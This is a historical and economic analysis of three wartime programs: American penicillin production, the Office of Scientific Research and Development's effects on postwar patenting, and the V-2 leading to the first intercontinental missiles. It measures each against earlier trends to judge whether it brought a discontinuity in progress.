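Penicillin output rose about five-thousandfold between early 1943 and June 1945. Higher yields per milliliter can explain at most a fiftyfold increase, so at least a hundredfold came from fermenting more liquid. Priority access to steel and equipment probably helped most by making this larger volume possible.

The price of 100,000 units of penicillin fell from $20 in 1943 to 55 cents in 1946 and less than ten cents in 1949. In *Penicillin Production*, Time reported during the war that fermentation tanks had helped cut the price by nearly 85 percent, partly because they halved the time the mold needed to grow.

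It is hard to estimate how many years of progress this represents, because nobody was selling penicillin before the program. The only available trend comes from the program's first years, when output rose from 10 million units a month in 1941 to 40 million in 1942. If output had kept quadrupling every year, it would have reached the June 1944 level in early 1948, so the jump put production nearly four years ahead of that trend. If output had instead kept growing by 30 million units a month each year, the jump would represent about 3,900 years of progress. An exponential trend makes more sense for a new product, but both trends are based on only two data points, and the jump is not robust in AI Impacts' sense.

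### The attempt to make penicillin without mold

In 1941 many chemists expected that growing mold to make penicillin would soon be obsolete. Yields were low and the product was impure. As late as April 1944 a pound of pure penicillin cost about $45,000 to make, according to Short's *Antibacterial Warfare* (2021). A chemist who knew the molecule's structure might be able to build it from cheap ingredients, as others had done with the sulfa drugs. The Committee on Medical Research therefore backed work on synthesis alongside fermentation, with nine companies, two universities and the Agriculture Department. Mailer and Mason, in *Penicillin*, count thirty-nine American laboratories that worked on the problem.

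Progress was slow because the samples were impure and the molecule was unusual. According to Swann, the Oxford chemists published a formula without sulfur although one of their tests had indicated sulfur, perhaps because earlier papers had ruled it out. In late 1943 Oxford proposed that penicillin contains a beta-lactam, a ring of only four atoms that breaks open easily, but chemists at the drug company Merck could not confirm this. The British and American molds were also making two different penicillins, which added to the confusion. X-ray studies of crystals at Oxford settled the structure only in 1945, and the American government withdrew its support that December, when there was still no practical process.

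A team at Cornell made a little synthetic penicillin afterwards, and Time's *Man-Made Penicillin* credits the wartime work with much of the groundwork. John Sheehan, a chemist at MIT, achieved the first complete synthesis in 1957. He had concluded that no known technique would work and spent about nine years developing new ones, with almost no competitors. Dozens of laboratories had hurriedly tried to assemble the molecule with methods that destroyed it. Fermentation suited a crash program better because workers could measure the yield of each batch and keep whatever raised it.

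The synthesis effort may also have slowed the successful fermentation effort. Gross and Sampat note that the prospect of cheap synthetic penicillin reportedly made companies reluctant to invest in fermentation plants. But knowledge from the synthesis research helped chemists in the 1950s develop new penicillins by modifying the natural molecule.

### Did fewer people die?

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) examined penicillin's effect on health, rather than factory output, by looking at syphilis, for which it quickly became the standard treatment. American deaths from syphilis fell by about 98 percent in the middle of the century, but the study found no discontinuity of more than ten years of progress between 1916 and 2015. The sharpest departure from the earlier trend, equal to five years of progress, came around 1940, before penicillin was widely available. In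 June 1942 there was still only enough American penicillin for about ten patients.

Reported cases show no large break either. The biggest change, in 1944, equaled about four years of progress at the earlier rate. But the figures begin in 1941, so the trend before mass production covers only three years, and AI Impacts says early penicillin may have affected the last of them.

The curve is smooth mainly because doctors could already cure syphilis. A year of injections of arsenic and bismuth compounds reportedly cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it. But the drugs were toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients stayed long enough to receive a curative dose. At those rates, the old treatment would have cured about 23 of every 100 patients who began it. Penicillin treatment took about eight days, so nearly all patients would finish, and about 85 of every 100 would be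 cured at the 85 percent success rate first reported in the United States. According to the medical review that AI Impacts used, this rate fell to 60 percent after May 1944, which would cut the gain from almost fourfold to less than threefold.

In *Penicillin and syphilis*, Grace (2015) estimated that penicillin might be worth thirty years of progress or more, measured by cures among everyone offered treatment. This estimate assumes that treatment had improved little since 1910, when the first arsenic drug replaced mercury, and Grace could not find the data to check. In its later study, AI Impacts guessed that penicillin caused no large discontinuity in the overall burden of treatment, because the step from mercury to arsenic had also been enormous.

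AI Impacts could not fully explain why syphilis deaths began to fall so fast before penicillin arrived. The Surgeon General had launched a national campaign of blood tests and clinics in 1938, which would have brought more people to the existing treatment. Death rates are also an imprecise measure of penicillin's effect, because syphilis usually kills many years after infection. Most of the deaths prevented by cures in 1944 would have occurred in the 1950s or later.

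Infected wounds look like a better case for a break in the trend. *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* reports that infection killed about 15 percent of wounded soldiers in the First World War and 3 percent in the Second, and credits penicillin. Short gives similar numbers but applies the 3 percent to one infection, gas gangrene. Two averages a generation apart cannot show when the death rate fell. Armies had almost no penicillin until 1943, so if the 3 percent covers the whole war, much of the improvement must have come from something else, such as sulfa drugs or better surgery.

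The strongest evidence for a break in the trend comes from infections that nothing else could treat. In early 1943 an Army hospital in Utah gave penicillin to soldiers with infected fractures, none of whom had responded to sulfa drugs. The results were good enough to convince the Army that penicillin was vital, although the hospital had no untreated group for comparison.

Doctors had also been treating pneumonia with sulfa drugs for several years before penicillin, so a fall in pneumonia deaths during the 1940s would be weak evidence of penicillin's effect unless deaths fell faster after 1944 than in the sulfa years. Histories of the program describe recoveries and output, which cannot show whether the decline sped up.

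### Who else could have made it

American companies were interested in penicillin before Florey arrived, and Merck, Squibb and Lilly had done some research on it. A team at Columbia University had also read the Oxford results, grown the mold and treated patients in October 1940.

Britain still matched the United States in penicillin output in the spring of 1943, when it made about 25 million units a week, or roughly 110 million a month. It fell behind when the Americans switched to fermentation tanks. British output reached 30 billion units a week in 1946, slightly above the American rate of June 1944, so Britain was about two years behind. It closed the gap with American strains and tank designs, and would have taken longer without them.

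Scientists at a yeast factory in occupied Delft had less help, starting work in 1943 with little more than Fleming's 1929 paper. They tested eighteen molds, chose a different species from Fleming's, and grew it in milk bottles while keeping their German guard drunk on gin. Gaynes reports that they produced penicillin from July 1944 and sold it from January 1946. A Swiss journal article smuggled to them in 1944 described the Allied methods, so their work was not wholly independent. Germany had tiny amounts of injectable penicillin by October 1944, but Allied bombing prevented mass production.

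Without the American program, several countries would therefore have had some penicillin by about 1945. Mass production also needed deep tanks, which Pfizer already knew how to run. A delay of two to five years seems likely, consistent with the four years from the exponential trend. Even a one-year delay would have mattered a great deal to soldiers. The Allies had about 300 billion units ready for the Normandy landings in June 1944, enough for about 300,000 patients, and Florey later wrote that without the American manufacturers there would not have been enough for all the severe casualties.

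### When the money stopped

The government lifted its restrictions on civilian sales in March 1945 and later sold its six plants to the companies that ran them, for less than half their cost. Production kept growing after the war, more than doubling each year on average, and in 1949 it was nearly twenty times its 1945 level. Pharmacies had replaced the Army as the main customer, and companies continued to breed better molds from the cantaloupe strain.

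The evidence best supports the view that the program brought this growth in penicillin production forward by a few years. The growth does not prove that production stayed permanently higher than it would have been without the program. Britain and the Netherlands were both selling the drug to the public by 1946, and peacetime demand would have drawn in American companies too.

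## American wartime research as a whole and invention after 1945

During the war, the American Office of Scientific Research and Development worked on dozens of problems, including radar and penicillin. Its records cover the failures as well as the famous successes, and economists have used them to study how the fields it funded developed up to 1970 and beyond.

### An agency that bought research

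In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution of Washington, took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. Roosevelt approved it, and the National Defense Research Committee began with eight members and no other staff. A year later Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which also covered medicine and could fund development as well as research.

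The committee decided from the start to pay universities and companies for research instead of building its own laboratories. This was radical because the federal government had funded little outside research except in agriculture, and many academics feared that the government would steer the work it funded. By October 1941 the agency's projects involved 78 percent of the country's leading physicists and 52 percent of its leading chemists.

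Gross and Sampat describe the contract as an invention. It stated the goal in general terms and left the method to the researchers. Contracts often ran for only six months, but both sides understood that the agency would extend them if the work went well. Researchers usually started weeks or months before anyone signed. The agency also paid overheads, which was new. Its first contracts let the government decide who would own any patents, and several companies refused to sign. A revised version let companies patent what they invented and gave the government a free license for military use.

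The agency spent $6.2 million in its first year and $142.5 million in its third. By mid-1946 it had spent about $536 million, roughly a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project, on more than 2,500 contracts. Seven of its larger fields show how widely it spread the money. Most of the figures for these fields begin in 1943, but those for fuzes, medicine and fission begin in 1940 or 1941.

| Field | Contracts, in millions of dollars |
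|---|---|
| Radar | 104.5 |
| Rockets | 85.2 |
| Submarine warfare | 33.9 |
| Proximity fuzes, which explode a shell near its target | 26.4 |
| Radar jamming and other radio work | 26.3 |
| All medicine | 24.7 |
| Nuclear fission, before the Army took over | 18.1 |

The money went to few institutions, with MIT and the California Institute of Technology together receiving 40 percent. Senator Harley Kilgore complained that the agency favored big business and a handful of universities, and he wanted peacetime funding to reach every region. Bush wanted the funding to go to the best scientists, wherever they were.

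It is hard to say how much the agency multiplied American research. Gross and Sampat put its spending at ten to a hundred times what the government had previously invested in research. *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of their work, puts the increase at more than double. Neither figure includes private research, so the formula for research effort is of little use here.

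### Following the money through the patents

For *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) transcribed the records of 2,254 contracts, excluding administrative and cancelled ones, and matched the inventions that contractors reported to American patents. After adding patents from the Manhattan Project, they identified 3,137 patented inventions that the agency had funded. At the height of the war, nearly one in eight American patents came from government-funded research, almost twice the highest share during the Cold War.

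They then divided the country's patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard. For each cluster they calculated the share of patents filed from 1941 to 1948 that the agency had funded. The share was 45.5 percent in Middlesex communications and far smaller in most other clusters.

Their main equation is

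ln(patents) = β × ln(wartime share) + a constant for each cluster + a constant for each year

with a separate β for every year from 1931 to 1970. The cluster constants remove lasting differences, such as Middlesex always having produced more patents than most counties, and the year constants remove national booms and slumps. What remains in β is how much more patenting grew in clusters with a larger wartime share.

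Before 1940, β was close to zero, so the clusters that later got the most money had not been growing unusually fast. It rose during the war, dipped when the war ended, and then climbed for two decades. Gross and Sampat report that doubling a cluster's wartime share went with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. These figures appear to be the raw values of β. In an equation with logarithms on both sides, doubling the share corresponds to 15 percent more patents when β is 0.2 and 23 percent more when β is 0.3.

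Their estimates for patents filed by companies show the steady climb. The last two columns convert β into the extra patenting that goes with a larger wartime share.

| Years | β | Twice the share | Ten times the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 | −0.007 | −0.5% | −2% |
| 1945–49 | 0.050 | 4% | 12% |
| 1950–54 | 0.080 | 6% | 20% |
| 1955–59 | 0.124 | 9% | 33% |
| 1960–64 | 0.159 | 12% | 44% |
| 1965–70 | 0.188 | 14% | 54% |

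This looks like a change of slope for the favored clusters, because their lead over the others was still widening twenty years after the agency closed. In Middlesex, the extreme case, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to about their prewar level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

The pattern holds when the researchers leave out California, Massachusetts, New Jersey or New York, and when they count patents per person. But it comes entirely from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s. Elsewhere the wartime money made no detectable difference, so there is little reason here to think a government could use such spending to start a technology center from nothing.

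The main weakness of the comparison is that Bush's staff did not hand out contracts at random. Gross and Sampat reply that the agency chose projects for their military urgency and contractors for their speed, and that heavily and lightly funded clusters had followed parallel paths in the 1930s. Those parallel paths support the comparison for established industries, but less so for a field like microwaves, which barely existed in 1935. Engineers in several countries were already building magnetrons by 1940, and communications in Middlesex might have grown quickly in the 1950s even without the contracts.

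### Why the growth continued

Gross and Sampat found that patents that did not cite the agency's patents accounted for the whole effect, so the growth did not come mainly from people building directly on the wartime inventions. Most of the growth also came from companies that had never worked for the agency.

Continued government spending is a more serious rival explanation, because clusters with more wartime money also had more government-funded patents in the 1950s and 1960s. Gross and Sampat adjusted for the government's share of each cluster's postwar patents, and the estimates barely changed. They also found similar effects in clusters with high and low government shares. This is good evidence, but it covers only research that led to patents with a recorded government interest. The military also bought enormous amounts of finished electronics, and a company can grow on such orders without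 filing a patent that the government has rights to.

The paper's own explanation is agglomeration, the advantage that companies and inventors get from working near others in the same field, where they can hire from the same pool of skilled people, share facilities and pick up each other's ideas. In line with this, companies with no earlier patents appeared in the funded clusters, and established ones moved in from other counties or other fields. The share of patents held by the biggest company fell. By the late 1960s, inventors in these clusters were also more likely to cite their neighbors, by about 15 percent of the average rate. The paper found no effect on county population or on the number of doctorates from local universities.

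Employment was also higher where the patents were, though the evidence for this is thinner. In 1980, in electrical and electronic manufacturing, county industries with at least one of the agency's patents had roughly 90 percent more employees than those with none. The researchers had no comparable prewar employment figures, so they could not check whether those counties were already ahead. The estimated effect of doubling the wartime share also changed between versions of the paper. The summary of the 2020 version gives 60 to 65 percent more employment, while the 2022 revision gives more than twice as much, with a margin of error wide enough to include almost no effect. New companies appeared more often in the funded places in every decade from the 1940s to the 1970s, but the records list only companies that survived until 1980.

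### The turn towards electronics

The agency's patents covered a very different mix of technologies from American patents in general. Radar made up 6.6 percent of them, against 0.2 percent of all patents from 1933 to 1940. Underwater sound, antennas and the pipes that carry microwaves were similarly overrepresented. The agency funded 12.5 percent of the American patents filed from 1941 to 1948 in nuclear and X-ray technology and 6.9 percent of those in communications, but only 1.7 percent of those in drugs.

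Gross and Sampat tested whether the agency's wartime funding changed the direction of invention after the war by comparing patents in the United States with those in Britain and France across 131 classes of technology. Comparing countries alone would be misleading, because the war had damaged Britain and France far more. They therefore examined whether the American lead grew more in the classes the agency had funded heavily than in those it had not funded, and found that it did. In the most heavily funded quarter of classes, American patenting after the war was over 40 percent higher than this comparison would predict, and the gap passed 50 percent by 1970. The classes had not diverged in this way before 1940.

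Gross and Sampat call this a permanent change in direction, mostly towards electronics and communications. Their data stop after 25 years, so "lasting" would be safer. They also did not adjust this comparison for Cold War spending, as they did the one between clusters. After 1950 the American military spent heavily on radar, missiles and nuclear weapons, in the same classes that the agency had favored. That later spending probably caused some of the turn towards electronics.

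### What the war crowded out

The economic historian Alexander Field argues that the war held American industry back. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, found that total factor productivity in manufacturing, the amount produced from a given quantity of labor and capital combined, fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945 and by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. Compounded, this means factories produced nearly a fifth less from the same inputs in 1945 than in 1941, and about a tenth less in 1948. Field (2008), in *The Impact of the Second World War on U.S. Productivity Growth*, had already found that productivity in the private economy outside farming grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after.

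The explanation is mostly what the factories had to make. According to Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, manufacturers had to switch abruptly to goods they had little experience with, while enemy action cut supplies of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, of oil. Workers got better at building ships and aircraft, but Field argues in a reply to the book's reviewers that most of this learning applied only to products that the country stopped making around the end of the war. According to *Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to a set of articles about the book, Field also thinks the war interrupted the progress in innovation and skills of the 1930s.

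This contradicts the long-standing view that wartime mobilization laid the foundations of postwar growth, which Field says the economist Robert Gordon has recently defended. Field's figures are strong evidence against the idea that mass-producing weapons made American factories more efficient, but weaker evidence about the value of wartime research. A bomber plant's productivity in 1944 does not measure the value of what physicists were learning at MIT, and the patent clusters took off in the 1950s, after the period Field measured. Productivity also grew faster after 1948. Gordon's supporters can interpret that as the delayed return on wartime research and investment, while Field's can interpret it as industry resuming its earlier progress.

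Patent filings measure more directly how much ordinary invention the war displaced. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reports that they fell by nearly 50 percent by 1943, as people and materials went into war production. Filings that eventually led to patents fell less in Gross's yearly counts, from 40,739 in 1939 to 28,459 in 1943, or 30 percent. If these filings had stayed at their 1939 level, there would have been about 42,000 more from 1941 to 1945, roughly one ordinary year's worth and thirteen times the number of patents that the agency funded.

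The 42,000 figure is rough. Inventors may have postponed some of those filings until after the war, and a patent for a magnetron was worth more than the average one. Still, the agency had to take scientists away from other work, because the country had few spare physicists in 1940.

### What secrecy did to later inventions

The government also kept existing inventions secret. A law of July 1940 let the Patent Office order an applicant to keep an invention secret and suspend the application for as long as the war required. Applicants could not appeal, and after 1941 they risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for disclosure. They could offer the invention to the government in the hope of being paid later. Officials issued more than 11,000 such orders, mostly in technologies needed for the war, and cancelled nearly all of those still in force on 30 November 1945. At the peak, over 60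 percent of one year's radar patents were under secrecy orders.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and public patents would be misleading. Most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same class and year, and used this variation to test whether the gap in later citations depended on how long the secrecy had lasted.

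Among companies and individuals without research contracts from Bush's agency, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely ever to be cited than patents that officials had reviewed and left public. Secret patents filed in 1945 were about 6 points more likely to be cited. Gross attributes this reversal to the shorter time they were kept secret, since officials seem to have applied much the same standard throughout. Contractors' patents showed no such effect, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share their inventions with military suppliers.

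Citations on American patents begin only in 1947, so Gross ran a second test that tracked technical words first used in the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents of 1940 appeared in fewer later patent titles than words from public ones, but the gap also reversed for patents filed towards the end of the war.

The missing citations were concentrated among patents filed three or four years after the secret ones. Later inventors cited the formerly secret patents about as often as the others. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed the next round of inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

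Secrecy's effect on companies lasted longer. Gross estimates that a company with all its wartime patent applications in a field under secrecy was 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field up to 1960 than a company with almost none. Patenting fell most among small companies, while the agency's contractors showed no clear change. Product catalogs from the chemical company Du Pont suggest that secrecy also kept goods off the market. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, a difference that had disappeared by 1949.

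The secrecy orders kept the technology out of public view. Words from secret patents became much more common in books from 1945, when the orders ended. Gross could not establish how much the secrecy hurt American invention as a whole, because the patent classes with the most secrecy were growing quickly both before and after the war.

### Direction, place or pace

The patent record most clearly shows a change in the direction of invention. American inventors moved towards electronics and communications, and the size of the shift in each patent class corresponded to its wartime funding, although Cold War funding was also partly responsible.

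Activity also moved between places, but it is unclear how much of the clusters' growth this explains. Suppose two clusters each produce 100 patents a year, and wartime money goes to one of them. If it adds 40 patents there and changes nothing elsewhere, the country gains 40. If inventors simply move until the clusters produce 117 and 83, the gap is still about 40 percent, but the country gains nothing. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish these cases. They found that patenting declined after the war in the least funded clusters, which suggests that some inventors or projects moved. Activity may also have shifted between fields, since Americans may have lost a little ground to foreign inventors in the classes that the agency had funded lightly.

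Nobody has shown that the program raised the pace of American invention overall. Total patenting rose sharply after the war, but there is no comparable country without the funding to measure the United States against. The growing lead of the funded clusters makes a lasting gain plausible, especially in electronics, where new companies kept appearing long after the agency closed. Any such gain has to be weighed against about a year of lost peacetime patenting, delays from secrecy and a fall in factory productivity. The net effect on the national total could have been positive or negative, and existing estimates are too indirect to show which.

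## The V-2 and the first intercontinental missiles, 1932 to 1958

At the official exchange rate, the German army spent more on the V-2 rocket alone than the roughly $536 million that Vannevar Bush's agency spread over dozens of problems. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, meaning that its engine burned only at the start of the flight and it then coasted to its target. It did Germany almost no good in the war, but by the end of 1958, Soviet and American engineers who had learned from it had flown missiles that could cross an ocean.

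### From a rocket club to the V-2

Karl Becker, who ran the German army's ballistics and munitions section, had worked on the Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from about 125 kilometers away in 1918. He wanted a weapon that could reach farther and carry more than any gun. According to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, the army recruited Wernher von Braun, a twenty-year-old engineering student, from a Berlin rocket club in the fall of 1932. A few months later the Nazis took power and spent heavily on rearmament, and the program grew to hundreds of people and then thousands. In 1936 Walter Dornberger, the artillery officer in charge, set the goal of carrying one tonne 270 kilometers, about twice the range of the Paris Gun with a hundred times its payload. The army and the air force opened a secret research center at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in May 1937.

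Von Braun's engineers worked up to the full size through a series of smaller rockets.

| Rocket | First flight | Engine thrust |
|---|---|---|
| A-2 | 1934 | 0.3 tonnes |
| A-3 and A-5 | 1937–38 | 1.5 tonnes |
| A-4 (the V-2) | 1942 | 25 tonnes |

The last step multiplied the thrust by about seventeen. A steam-driven pump forced alcohol and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber. The engineers had no time to develop one large injector to spray them in, so they fitted eighteen small ones as a stopgap.

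Guidance was harder. Gruen (1998) explains in *Preemptive Defense*, a US Air Force history, that the crew could control the V-2 only while its engine was running. Gyroscopes sensed its direction, and vanes in the exhaust steered it. When the rocket reached the right speed for its target, a device on board or a radio signal shut off the engine. The range of a projectile grows with the square of its speed, so a missile 1 percent too fast when its engine shut off would overshoot by about 2 percent, or more than 5 kilometers on a 270-kilometer flight. Dornberger's engineers expected the V-2 to land within a kilometer of its target, which would have required a speed accurate to about a fifth of a percent. In practice it could hit only a target the size of a large city.

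Test crews launched the first V-2 on 13 June 1942. Its guidance failed, as did the guidance on the second in August. The third flew 190 kilometers on 3 October. Many more failures followed, and in the winter of 1943–44 missiles on training launches kept breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere.

### Deadlines and priority

Before the war, the army expected to have the missile ready in 1943. In September 1939 Dornberger persuaded the army's commander to declare it urgent, and in return accepted a deadline of September 1941. Becker soon asked for it by May 1941. The first V-2s landed in Paris and London in September 1944, three years after the deadline Dornberger had accepted and later than the army had expected before the war.

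Dornberger's memoirs blame Hitler for the V-2's delays. Gruen repeats their story that Hitler dreamed in March 1943 that the rocket would never reach England, and then held up its funding for two months. Neufeld found no evidence for the dream except Dornberger's recollection, and no sign that it affected the work. But the project did face real quarrels over priority. In November 1939 Hitler cut its steel from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000. As every service pushed its own projects into the top priority class, officials kept inventing higher classes, until the lower ones meant nothing. Neufeld estimates that all this delayed the missile by a few months at most, and that crowding in the top class may have added a few more, but the long delays came from the technology.

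The steel cut mainly hurt a factory that the army had ordered in 1938, four years before a V-2 flew. Hitler reasonably asked why Germany should build a factory for an unproven weapon. Building the factory competed with the research center for scarce workers, and if it had opened early, it would have produced missiles that fell apart in flight. After a British air raid in August 1943, the Armaments Ministry and the SS moved production into tunnels in central Germany, where concentration camp prisoners assembled the missiles.

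Once the program had thousands of staff, extra priority seems to have done little to speed it up, because the engineers had to launch a rocket, find out why it failed and build another. This suggests a low λ in the formula for research effort, at least in the later years.

### What Germany got for its money

Neufeld puts the cost at around two billion marks. At the official prewar rate of about 2.5 marks to the dollar, that is about $800 million, more than a third of the cost of the Manhattan Project and over seven times the value of the Radiation Laboratory's contracts. The official rate was artificial, so these comparisons are rough.

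Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, says the German army launched about 3,000 V-2s. Together they carried about 3,000 tonnes of warheads, an amount that Allied bombers could drop in one night. In a National WWII Museum interview, *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), he estimates that the missile killed about 5,000 people and that at least 10,000 prisoners died because of its production. The V-1, a small pilotless jet that the air force developed as a rival, cost at most a tenth as much. Because defenders could shoot it down, it also drew more Allied planes and guns away from other work.

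The military history site Weapons and Warfare gives an American estimate that producing V-weapons in 1944 and 1945 took as many resources as 24,000 fighters would have, though Germany did not necessarily lose that many planes as a result. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found in its *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) that V-weapons did not directly take much production from the aircraft industry, although they sometimes competed with it for labor and materials. The Survey also doubted whether Germany had the fuel and pilots for many more aircraft.

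Neufeld thinks the V-2 came too early, because a ballistic missile needed a nuclear warhead and much better guidance to be worth its price. The more common view is that it came too late to change the war. German leaders did not connect missiles with nuclear weapons because they did not expect an atomic bomb before the war ended.

### The altitude record

The rocket did set records for height. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) tracks the greatest height reached by man-made objects, mainly from the balloons of the 1780s onward.

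| Year | Object | Height | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1803 | Balloon | 7.3 km | 1,693 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun shell | 42.3 km | 227 |
| 1942 | V-2 | 85 km | 120 |
| 1944 | V-2 | 174.6 km | 11 |
| 1957 | Metal pellets, after one day | 864,000 km | 35 |

The figure of 120 years for 1942 implies that the earlier record had been rising by about 300 meters a year. But an exponential curve through the balloon of 1803 and the Paris Gun grows by about 1.5 percent a year, and the V-2 was only about 22 years ahead of that curve. AI Impacts does not count the V-2's jump as robust. The earlier trend is also a poor guide to what was technically possible. Every record between the balloons of the early 1800s and the rockets of the 1950s came from the German military, and nobody else was trying very hard to send things that high. Grace suggests that the Paris Gun had been feasible for some time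 before anyone found it worth building.

An ordinary V-2, fired more steeply than usual, set the 1944 record. A projectile fired straight up rises twice as high as the same one fired at 45 degrees, and the new record was almost exactly double the old. The steeper angle could account for nearly all of the gain.

AI Impacts found no surprising progress between the last record V-2 in 1946 and 1957, but the trend it used for comparison had become much steeper. In October 1957 an American rocket and explosive charges sent small metal pellets out of Earth's gravity. They went more than 600 times farther than anything before them, so the previous record must have been below about 1,400 kilometers. If it was close to that, record heights had grown by about 17 percent a year since 1944, compared with 1.5 percent before the war. The faster growth lasted well beyond the German program, but it cannot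 all be credited to the V-2, because governments kept paying for larger rockets throughout that period.

### The R-7 and Atlas

In May 1946 the Soviet government began a large missile program based on German technology, according to the chronology at RussianSpaceWeb. In August it made Sergei Korolev chief designer of long-range missiles, and in October it moved dozens of German rocket engineers to the Soviet Union. Korolev's team first copied the V-2, then extended the design's range to 600 and 1,200 kilometers.

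In May 1954 the government approved the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Soviet hydrogen bombs were still very heavy, so the rocket had to lift a warhead of about five tonnes. It needed roughly 400 tonnes of thrust at launch, sixteen times that of the V-2. Korolev's engineers grouped twenty main combustion chambers, each about as powerful as the V-2's, instead of developing a single huge engine. The first launch failed on 15 May 1957. On 21 August an R-7 flew about 6,000 kilometers to the Kamchatka peninsula, though its dummy warhead broke up on the way down. Six weeks later another R-7 put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit.

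The R-7 was a poor weapon. According to New Space Economy, crews needed up to twenty hours to prepare it for launch, and American spy planes could easily find its enormous launch sites. It entered service in 1959, and better missiles soon replaced it. But because it was designed to carry heavy bombs, it had the power to be an excellent space launcher.

In the United States, the aircraft company Consolidated Vultee, later called Convair, began studying a long-range missile in April 1946. The Air Force canceled the project the next year and revived it as Atlas in 1951 with little money. The Army also wanted the weapon, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* reports that Air Force leaders of the 1940s saw the missile's potential but regarded it as a threat to the manned bomber.

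American policy changed once physicists could make hydrogen bombs light. A lighter warhead could fly on a smaller rocket, and its explosion was big enough that a miss of a few kilometers no longer mattered much. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann recommended a crash program. General Bernard Schriever took charge that summer, and a separate company directed the engineering across all the contractors. President Eisenhower gave the ICBM the highest national priority in September 1955. Air Force spending on ballistic missiles rose from a few million dollars a year in the early 1950s to more than a billion by the end of the decade.

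Schriever's method was called concurrency. Engineers tested the Atlas missile while factories prepared to build it, construction crews dug its bases and the Air Force trained the men who would fire it. Schriever also hired second suppliers for the main parts and had another company build a backup missile, Titan. The German army had also tried to overlap development and production, but on one unproven design and with too few workers for both. Concurrency saved time, but it meant rebuilding bases and missiles whenever tests forced a design change. The first Atlas launch failed in June 1957. The first successful flight, on 17 December 1957, covered a short distance, and an Atlas flew its full intercontinental range on 28 November 1958. The missile entered service in September 1959, and the Air Force had retired it by 1965.

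### Why a steady climb produced a 500-year jump

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* tracks how fast a weapon could be sent across the Atlantic. Until 1957 the record was the speed of the fastest ship or aircraft able to make the trip, and the Lockheed Constellation, a 1945 airliner, had reached 288 knots. AI Impacts estimates the R-7's speed at about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. That speed is uncertain, but a missile at 2,314 knots would still have been about 100 years ahead, which implies that the old record was rising by about 20 knots a year. The earlier record is based on passenger aircraft, and counting American jet bombers of the 1950s, which could cruise at nearly 500 knots, would shorten the jump by about ten years.

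Crossing speed is a threshold metric, as it was for the aircraft that lacked the range to cross the Atlantic before 1919. With ballistic missiles, the link between range and speed is a matter of physics. A missile that coasts must already be going fast enough to arrive when its engine stops. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed v travels a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 meters per second per second. Its horizontal speed is v/√2, and so

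horizontal speed = √(gR/2)

The table applies this to two real rockets and to the shortest Atlantic crossing. The last column compares each speed with an aircraft record of 300 knots that rises by 20 knots a year.

| | Range | Speed needed | Years ahead of aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2, October 1942 | 190 km | 1,900 knots | 80 |
| Soviet R-5, 1953 | 1,200 km | 4,700 knots | 220 |
| Shortest Atlantic crossing | 2,600 km | 6,900 knots | 330 |

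The V-2 was already more than six times as fast as the Constellation, but it did not count on this measure because it could not cross an ocean. Rockets could therefore improve for fifteen years without changing the record. A ballistic missile that could just cross had to travel at about 7,000 knots, so the first one was bound to raise the record by more than three centuries of progress at the previous rate. If the minimum range had been 190 kilometers, the same series of rockets would have produced a smaller jump in 1942.

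As Grace points out, the threshold alone does not guarantee a jump. Rockets also had to be improving faster than aircraft, and the threshold had to imply a speed far above the existing record.

### Could anyone have predicted the date?

Grace argues that someone watching rockets improve could have forecast the jump. The ranges of the main German and Soviet missiles allow a rough test of this claim.

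| Date | Missile | Range |
|---|---|---|
| October 1942 | V-2 | 190 km |
| 1948 | R-1, a copy of the V-2 | 270 km |
| 1950 | R-2 | 600 km |
| 1953 | R-5 | 1,200 km |
| August 1957 | R-7 | 6,000 km |

Between 1942 and 1953, missile range doubled about every four years. At that rate, it would reach 2,600 kilometers, the shortest crossing, in late 1957, within months of the R-7's flight. It would not reach 6,000 kilometers, the distance the R-7 flew, until 1962. Among the Soviet missiles from 1948 to 1953 alone, range doubled about every two years, which moves the two dates to 1955 and early 1958. A straight line from 1942 to 1953 does much worse, giving about 1968 and 2003.

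A forecaster in 1953 who assumed exponential growth would therefore have expected a missile able to cross the Atlantic within about five years, and would have been right. Measured by range, the R-7 was between a few months and five years ahead of those exponential trends. It was ahead of the slower trend because Korolev's bureau had dropped a planned 3,000-kilometer missile and gone straight to an intercontinental one. The trends rest on a handful of data points, and they held only because governments kept paying. A forecaster who looked only at the transatlantic speed record would have had no warning of such a missile.

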